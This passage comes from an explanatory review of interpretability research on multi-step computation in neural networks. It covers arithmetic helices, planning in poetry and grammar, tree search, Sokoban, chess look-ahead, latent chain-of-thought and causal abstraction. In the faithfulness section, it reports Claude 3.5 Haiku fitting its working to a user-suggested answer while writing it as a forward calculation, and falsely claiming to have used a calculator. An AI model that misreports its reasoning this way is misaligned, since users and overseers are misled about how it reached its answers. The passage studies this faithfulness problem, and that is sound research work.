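with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where C is a fitted matrix. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a circle, like a hand on a clock, and the plain term a stretches the circles into a helix. To add two numbers, the model would then only have to add their angles.

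| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart there, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10, so a small error would make the last digit wrong. Using both circles solves this, much as Haiku's exact and approximate paths do.

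Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J by patching in the fitted curve instead of the real activation. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard compression to the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the compression, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

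They also found that the helix for a + b describes the activations at the last token well, and they take this as compelling evidence that the models add by rotation. It is good evidence about how the models store the sum, but lookup rules could produce the same helix.

The two accounts overlap. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both find that attention carries the numbers to the last token, where MLPs compute the answer. A neuron that responds to one angle on the circle with period 10 would look like a heuristic for sums ending in 5. The remaining dispute is whether the MLPs apply one operation to all numbers or many separately learned rules. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings on Haiku broadly consistent with the heuristics account. Neither account has the model working from the units to the tens.

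### A later word that shapes earlier ones

A language model writes from left to right, but it doesn't have to choose its words in that order. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the last word.

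Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, which favour phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed the rabbit features, the model used a different transition that suited "habit".

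They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one of the failures, injecting "rabbit" after a line about falling rain produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the idea had influenced the line even though the word never appeared.

The computation is still a forward chain, from the rhyme to "rabbit" and from "rabbit" to "like", but a reader who arranged the steps in the order of the words would have it backwards. It is also unclear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the rest or their transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

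### What counts as a plan?

Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations isn't enough to show a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later outputs easily, though it needs no plan to produce them. They require the model to have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

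1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" could meet the first condition. It would fail the second unless it also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

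Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and in its graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for "an".

Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences where the models had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences where the models had been wrong, and boosting random features did not. Predictions hardly changed in sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models tend to predict "a" anyway.

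When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effects became much weaker. The influence must therefore pass largely through the features for "a" and "an", rather than come from a chance overlap between the "accountant" direction and the one for "an". They also found similar planning for "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where it is much less plausible that the model treats the phrase as a single long word, as it might with "an accountant". Models below 14 billion parameters sometimes worked out the right number and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

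The results on couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which supports forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered and the original second lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lines had not prepared for it any better than the originals.

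Their graphs suggest that Qwen mostly improvises. It writes much of the second line with little regard for the rhyme, then detects that the line is about to end and attends back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound. This fits with an attempt by Nanda's team, which failed to reproduce Claude's poetry results on a larger Qwen model. The larger models did plan over short distances in some cases. For example, a feature for "night" led to the phrase "in the night".

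Qwen and Haiku are hard to compare directly because Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure whether the altered lines made the new ending easier to reach. Planning generally increases with scale, and forward planning develops first. Architecture may matter too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes having information about a future word from storing it at a particular place in the forward pass, and finds that storing it this way depends on both the model's size and its architecture.

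### Climbing a tree from the goal

Puzzles with a known solution method allow a stricter test than poems, because there is no agreed procedure for writing a poem to compare with the model's. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small six-layer transformer to find paths through 16-node trees. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order, then the goal and the root, and the model must write the path from root to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

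Suppose the root of a tree, node 1, leads to nodes 2 and 3, and the goal, node 5, lies below node 2. The edges leaving node 1 don't show which branch leads to the goal, but each node has only one parent, so there is only one path up from node 5. For this reason, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a model as having to find the path from goal to root before it can write the path from root to goal.

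Brinkmann and colleagues found that their network works backward from the goal in a single forward pass, the reverse of the order in which it writes the path. The first layer links each node to its parent and copies the goal to the last token. In each later layer, attention looks up the parent of the current node and copies it to the last token, so six layers can climb up to five steps.

The test they used, causal scrubbing, replaces an activation with one from another input that should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right. Their hypothesis says that the attention head in layer 3, for example, finds the node two steps above the goal. They therefore replaced its output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. If L is the model's loss (its error), the performance that survives is

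recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

For paths of up to five steps, this was close to 100%. A network that recognised the pattern of the whole tree should have done much worse, because the rest of the second tree was different.

On longer paths, the same network also climbs from several other nodes in parallel, stores the results at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the last token. Replacing the stored results had no effect on paths of up to four steps and almost none at five, but a clear effect beyond that. The network also has a fallback rule that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. So even in a model this small, whether the answer comes from a chain depends on the length of the path. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards, though they expect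 other orders to work similarly.

### Plans that grow from both ends

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

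For each square, trained probes read which way the network would next push a box from it. Together, these readings showed several routes growing at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network appeared to form an obvious route, detect that it was blocked and replace it.

To test whether the plan causes behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They left the board unchanged but edited the network's internal state to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the way to go. After edits at the most responsive layer, the network moved its own piece along the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits with random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. The board still favoured the short route, so a simple reaction to its layout can't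 explain the change. The experiment shows that the plan guides behaviour, but the evidence that the network evaluates alternatives comes mainly from observing examples.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the missing mechanism in a network of the same design. It identifies 59 channels that store future moves. Erasing these channels' memory between moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

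The network's weights extend each stored path one square at a time, from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative path. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This is perhaps the best evidence that the network doesn't rely on memorised patterns, because strengthening patterns memorised from small boards would probably not solve a board sixteen times as large.

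### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder case because good players rely on both calculation and pattern recognition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token.

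They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Patching between the original and changed boards should then mostly reveal what Leela does beyond the simple patterns that both networks recognise.

In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activation at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. Across the puzzles, corrupting the layer 10 activation at the destination of the third move (White's second) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Corrupting the most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the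 log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Two narrower interventions weaken the general pattern-matching explanation. One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination, which should hide the move's consequences. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

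These results show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, in positions chosen because they seemed to require it. They don't show that Leela compares several lines, as a full search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela does consider several lines and that it processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

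Even a working look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied a version of the logit lens to the same network and found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. On these puzzles, the look-ahead tests gave much the same pattern as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. Later layers had replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

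An experimenter who had correctly identified the look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where false examples in the prompt cause later layers to override a correct answer that can be read from earlier layers.

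## How are steps traced when the reasoning runs over many tokens?

Most of the chains described so far took place within one forward pass. When the reasoning runs over many tokens, each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. Ordinary models pass these results on as written text, but some models are specially trained to pass them on as vectors instead of text.

Text is easy to read but may not describe the computation that produced it. Vectors are much harder to read, and because they come one after another, they look like steps even if the model doesn't use them that way.

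### Passing vectors forward instead of words

Coconut, a training method from 2024, feeds a model's final-layer vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. If h_t is the final-layer vector at step t, the next input is

e_t+1 = g(h_t)

where g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of these latent vectors, often six, the model goes back to producing words and gives its answer. Training begins with examples of written reasoning and replaces the written steps with latent vectors in stages.

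A related method, CODI, trains one model both as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and as a student that uses latent vectors instead. Training makes the student's activations just before the answer resemble the teacher's. Neither method requires a particular vector to represent a particular step.

### A search pattern without the mechanism

Coconut's developers tested it on invented statements such as "Every dax is a wug", followed by a question such as whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The statements form a graph, and the model must find which of the two words it can reach from Rex. The developers decoded the latent vectors and found several candidates at first, then a growing preference for those leading to the right answer. This looks like a breadth-first search, which explores every branch to the same depth before going deeper.

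Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that had the same staged training as Coconut but used learned placeholder tokens instead of latent vectors, so it passed no vectors forward. When they kept the latent vectors but disrupted the order of Coconut's training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the training schedule and isn't evidence that the latent vectors carry out a search.

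The result was similar for arithmetic. CODI's latent vectors often decode to intermediate results from the written solution, which earlier work took as a sign that the model uses them as a scratchpad. But the control's placeholders matched those results more often overall. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less for later steps.

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the latent vectors, or placeholders, when testing the models. Each model was a version of GPT-2 small.

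| Model | Graph questions | Vectors removed | Arithmetic | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut didn't need its latent vectors at all on the graph questions, where the search pattern appeared, but it lost most of its accuracy without them on arithmetic. The model with disturbed training improved, possibly because it went back to writing out its steps. Its accuracy of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained only on written reasoning.

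The patching results were consistent with the removal results. Restoring the latent vectors in a corrupted run recovered nothing on graph questions, but on arithmetic in Coconut and CODI, restoring all of them together recovered more than restoring the prompt.

Aswal and colleagues argue that the model's use of the vectors is a matter of degree, even on graph questions. They found the directions in each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive and multiplied them by up to 100. In both Coconut and the control, this changed more answers than amplifying random directions. But such large changes probably take the vectors far outside their natural range, so the experiment shows only that these directions can affect the answer, not that they normally do.

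### Can one vector hold several candidates?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut and decoded their latent vectors on graph questions. The final answer dominated the decoded output from the first vector onward, whereas a step-by-step search would have shown the next word along the path. The models had apparently found the answer while processing the question and then copied it forward, which would explain why removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point.

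In small models trained from scratch, by contrast, the next word on the path was usually the most probable, but wrong neighbours kept a noticeable share of the probability, and the most probable word changed from one vector to the next. This is the best evidence in these studies that a latent vector can hold several candidates.

Removing the vectors from a two-layer model of this kind cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because these models had learned in training to name the first word on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. A model with no vectors may have named a word from the wrong place on the path. Replacing the vectors with the same number of vectors from another question would be a better test.

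Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also examined Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds a model a weighted mixture of words. In QwQ-32B, the mixture produced almost the same activations as its highest-weighted word alone. On average, the mixture contained little else, since the average entropy of the weights was 0.18, about the same as for 96% of one word and 4% of another.

Whether candidates coexist can also depend on the readout. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, selected yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts. At each latent vector, they calculated

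coexistence = min(p_yes, p_no)

When they used a fixed answer template, the score was low throughout. With a separate probing prompt, it was much higher until it fell at the last vector. They infer that the vectors retain the alternative answer after the output has begun to favour one. This may be right, but a readout that couldn't distinguish yes from no would also reach the maximum score of 0.5, because it would give each 50%.

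### A task with ordered steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task with known intermediates. Starting from s₁ = x₁, the model has to compute

s_t = s_t−1 × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the answer is 14 × 3 + 1 = 43.

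In this two-step version, Liang and Pan could decode the intermediate from all six latent vectors. The last input went directly to the answer position by a separate route. To find where the intermediate mattered, they changed the second input and restored activations from the original run. Restoring the activations at the marker just before the first latent vector recovered every answer. Restoring those at the first vector recovered around 80% of answers, and at the second up to about 70%, but restoring those at later vectors recovered none.

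Some of the later vectors were still usable, however. When Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one latent vector, any of the first four recovered most of the accuracy. Restoring the third vector probably failed because the first two still carried the wrong value. Redundancy like this can hide a state that the model is able to use.

Both intermediate results appeared in three-step problems. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two appeared, and giving the model more latent vectors didn't produce a longer sequence. When a prime such as 41 replaced 50, the intermediate results disappeared and accuracy fell sharply.

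Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each step destroys. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, which erases most of the difference between earlier histories. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 lose some information. In a long sequence, less than one step follows the last such loss on average, so the model often needs only the last few inputs and a rough summary of the early steps. Dividing by 41 instead makes every step reversible, so the whole history matters. They found the same pattern in a second set of tasks, where they controlled the loss directly.

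This is a convincing reason a model might skip some of the steps it appears to need. The prime number results are less informative about hidden chains because those models largely failed to learn the task.

### Measuring influence between vectors

Li and colleagues measured the importance of each latent vector by setting it to zero and letting the model continue. This changed 10 to 20% or more of the arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. The effects were smaller in models built on stronger base models.

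They then drew a map of influence. For each pair of steps, they set vector t to zero, let the later vectors respond, and read the answer's probabilities from a later vector s. The strength of the link is

W_t,s = average KL(p_s ‖ p_s after zeroing t)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In written reasoning, the strongest link from each step usually led to the next step. Among latent vectors, it often led several steps ahead, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early vector to the last.

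W measures total effects, so it doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that influence often bypasses the vectors in between. In a pure chain of six vectors where the answer becomes readable only in the sixth, zeroing the first would hardly affect the answer read from the second but would strongly affect the one read from the sixth. The map would show a long jump even though no vector was bypassed. To test for a real bypass, we would zero the first vector while holding the second to fifth at their ordinary values.

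### Why the studies disagree

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. It describes latent vectors as faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps, and the early vectors as critical causal hubs. A simple linear map could predict the activations of written reasoning from the latent vectors, and small edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1% of answers.

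Chang and colleagues' other interventions support a weaker conclusion. Removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Transplanting the whole sequence from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. If the vectors contained most of the solution, transplanting them should have changed far more answers. The edits are weaker evidence because they were calculated to favour the correct answer, which would probably work on many vectors the model attends to.

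Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that a model uses a vector because information can be read from it. The task also matters: removing the vectors does no harm on graph questions but hurts GPT-2's performance on arithmetic. Model strength may explain some of the rest. Chang and colleagues studied models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model may do more of the reasoning while processing the question. This explanation is tentative because the training recipes also differed.

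### When the text and the computation differ

When a model writes out its reasoning, later forward passes can use both the words and, through attention, the activations at earlier positions. The model can therefore carry forward information that it never writes down.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 clearly doesn't match how it computed the sum. The model doesn't carry the 1, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked about its method, it described doing so. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have contributed to the answer.

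In another example, where the reasoning came before the answer, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Haiku had worked backwards to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer, but it wrote the calculation in the usual order.

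Without the hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. On a similar question with an easy square root, the graph did match what Haiku wrote, so the model's descriptions of its calculations are only sometimes accurate.

The cosine example also shows why a written step can affect the answer and still be misleading. Once 0.8 is in the text, the model can use it in the multiplication. If changing 0.8 to 0.6 changed the answer, that would show that the model uses the number, but not how the model got it.

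### Deleting and resampling a written step

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure a sentence's influence by resampling. They keep the text before the sentence, have the model write many new continuations from that point, and compare the resulting answers with those the model gives when the original sentence is present. Deleting the sentence could also show whether the answer changes, but it leaves a gap that the model might never have produced.

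*Thought Branches* (2025) gives the measure as

importance = KL(p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence))

counting only continuations whose new sentence differs enough in meaning from the original. Suppose the model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time with the original sentence, but splits evenly between them without it. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the sentence makes no difference, it is 0.

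In two distilled reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty were more important than those that calculated something or recalled a fact. The models may still use their calculations. If we remove "6 + 9 = 15", the model can easily work it out again, while a different plan may send it in another direction. Resampling measures how much depends on writing a sentence at a given point, not how much depends on its content.

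*Thought Branches* reports that reasoning models often regenerate a deleted idea later in the text, and it defines a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep its content from returning. It also measures a sentence's importance using only continuations in which that content never appears. This is closer to what we want to know, but continuations in which an obvious idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may have misunderstood the problem, and that could account for some of the change in the answers.

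### Four interventions with nearly the same result

Different interventions might be expected to reveal different roles for a step. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tried four on single steps in mathematical reasoning:

1. They deleted the step.
2. They replaced it with filler of the same length, such as "Let me think...".
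3. They replaced it with a paraphrase.
4. They replaced its activations with the average of those the same step produced in ten other reasoning texts.

The fourth keeps the words but removes most of what the model had computed about this problem at those positions, so it could expose computation that doesn't appear in the text.

The four interventions gave highly correlated results across all the models and datasets. In the vast majority of cases, none of them meaningfully changed whether the model reached the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. For example, in a problem about arithmetic progressions, one model derived the expression 1600p − 780 and wrote it at least four times, so deleting any one copy leaves the others. This is the OR arrangement described earlier, in which each of two routes looks unnecessary when tested alone.

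They also measured how far each intervention moved the activations at later steps. Deletion and filler generally moved them further than the other two, but the results were again correlated across interventions, and the differences didn't sort the steps into useful functional types. The correlation isn't very reassuring, because a paraphrase preserves a step's meaning. If it disturbs later activations at much the same steps as deletion does, the measure may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

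Removing many steps together gives a clearer result. Nikankin and colleagues first removed steps that gave away the answer and cut everything after the point where the model could already answer. They then looked for a short set of the remaining steps that met two conditions: the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five attempts, and the shortened text remained reasonably probable for the model.

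| Order in which they tried removals | Share of steps left |
|---|---|
| By influence, measured inside the model | 18–31% |
| Random | 22–33% |
| By the judgement of another language model that read the text | 31–43% |

Most steps could therefore be removed together. The judge did worse than random choice, but the procedure may explain part of the gap, because the random version tested every step for removal. Using internal influence worked better than random choice in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by a small margin.

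A trained probe could also distinguish important steps from removable ones with about 80% accuracy, before the model had written any later steps. It worked about as well when the labels came from random removals, so it wasn't just recovering the influence scores used to choose the steps.

These results apply only to problems that passed all the filters, which for the 14-billion-parameter model on the larger dataset were 1,022 of 5,280. Several short sets may each be enough to produce the answer, in which case the order of removal determines which copy of a repeated result counts as important. The set that is found may also not be the one the model relied on in the original run.

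### Detecting faulty steps from their graphs

Another approach is to detect a faulty written step from the computation behind it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. They built an attribution graph for each written step and summarised it in numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

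The reported metric is AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Test questions | Best other method | Trained on the same task | Best when trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
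| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 69.6% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 57.0% | 70.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But the classifier transferred poorly to new tasks, so it hadn't learned a general sign of bad reasoning. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

On arithmetic, the shape of the graph contributed less to the score than the features' activation and influence did. Leaving out the measures of how nodes connect lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out activation and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

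Zhao and colleagues also claim that these signs of error play a causal role. Their main example is the expression (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). After correctly finding that 5 + 9 = 14, the model wrote 7 × 14 = 98, although it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a strongly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second example, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

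These interventions show that individual features can change the next written step in the model with transcoders, but they are much weaker evidence that the patterns used by the classifier cause errors. Only an addition and a multiplication remained in the expression, so suppressing a feature that promotes multiplication would favour addition whatever had caused the mistake. A stronger test would use the same rule to choose a feature at each of many flagged steps, compare suppressing it with suppressing other active features, and count how many correct steps the suppression breaks. It would also repeat the successful interventions in the original model.

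## Can an algorithm be matched to a network, and is the match unique?

Most of the interventions described above test one intermediate, or one link between two. Researchers who use causal abstraction try to test a complete algorithm, which is harder. They write down the algorithm, pair each of its steps with a part of the network, and check whether changing a step has the same effect as changing the part paired with it. If this always holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that stays accurate under intervention.

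### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The network might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses, if either.

An interchange intervention can distinguish between two algorithms for a + b + c, one that stores a + b and then adds c, and another that stores b + c and then adds a. This is activation patching, with the expected output computed from an algorithm. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source input. If we run the first algorithm on the base but replace its stored a + b with the source's value, 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If we run the second and replace its stored b + c with the source's value, 12,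 it outputs 1 + 12 = 13. We then run the network on the base input, replace its activation at some location L with the one from the source input, and compare its output with these two results.

| What location L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| c | 10 |
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a + c | 13 |
| The whole total | 16 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough, since the output could also be 13 if L holds a + c. Some pairs can't distinguish the partial sums at all. Geiger and colleagues' illustration uses (4, 5, 6) as the source, and all three partial sums then predict 12 because each number rises by 3. With (4, 6, 8) as the source, they predict 13, 15 and 14, so a single swap would distinguish them.

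If A is the algorithm, S its stored sum and N the network, the match requires

A(base, with S from the source) = N(base, with L from the source)

for every base and every source. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million such equations. The number the algorithm sets aside, c, needs its own location and its own test.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a realistic task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A tree-shaped logical algorithm had generated the labels. A model based on BERT, an early Google language model, got 88% of new examples right, and its internal states partly matched the algorithm. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such match.

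### What a score of 90% leaves open

Because real matches are usually partial, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps where network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. A score of 100% establishes a match only for the swaps tested, and a score of 90% leaves more doubt about the match than a reader might expect.

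Some agreement is coincidence. Suppose L holds b + c and we test whether it holds a + b. The two predictions agree whenever a and c change by the same amount, which happens 6.7% of the time with random digits, so a score of 90% would be far above coincidence. Coincidence is much more common on a yes-or-no task. If half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a location the network never uses scores 50%. A score of 90% then means that only 80% of the swaps that should have changed the answer did so.

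The pattern of failures also matters, because they might be scattered at random or might all come from one kind of input on which the network does something else. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) met this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, when they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. For each value the model might store, they then searched every layer for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that behaved like that value.

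Up to layer 4, the model stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it stored only the total. In between, none of the partial sums fitted completely. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because attention only covers earlier tokens, so the model can combine the first two before it reaches the third. Pîslar and colleagues infer that a layer in this range holds different quantities for different inputs, but a middling score could also mean that it holds a half-finished sum on every input.

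They solve this by combining algorithms, assigning some inputs to one order of addition and some to another. Inputs that fit neither go to a default algorithm with no intermediate value. They measure the strength of the combined hypothesis by how many inputs it explains with a real intermediate value, and they find that greater strength comes with lower accuracy. This is more honest than reporting one average, but it also gives the researcher more freedom, because sorting inputs by the algorithm they happen to fit will raise the score even if the sorting means nothing.

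The hypothesis that some part of the layer determines the total scored 100% at every layer. This is unsurprising, because the information has to pass through each layer somehow. We can learn less from a perfect score for a vague algorithm than from a mediocre score for a specific one.

### Learning where a variable lies

An interchange intervention needs a location, and a variable may not occupy any neuron of its own. Suppose two neurons hold

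u = 0.8(a + b) + 0.6c

v = 0.6(a + b) − 0.8c

and the network outputs 1.4u − 0.2v, which works out to a + b + c. With the base and source inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), swapping u alone gives 16.08 and swapping v alone gives 5.92. Neither is close to 12, so someone testing single neurons would conclude that the network never computes a + b. If we instead swap only the part of the activation that lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the output is exactly 12.

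Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. If h_base and h_source are the two activations, and R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. Grant and colleagues describe the method as splitting the activation into one part for each variable in the algorithm and a leftover part for everything else. The researcher has to choose k. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns the size of each part. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it to study Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

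*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and reported perfect matches for two variables: whether two things were equal, and whether one word's meaning implied another's, as "dog" implies "animal". The implication variable could be broken down further, into separate representations of the two words, but the equality variable could not. Every swap of the implication variable had therefore come out as the algorithm predicted even though the network was storing the words and not only the relation between them.

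### Testing what a hypothesis leaves out

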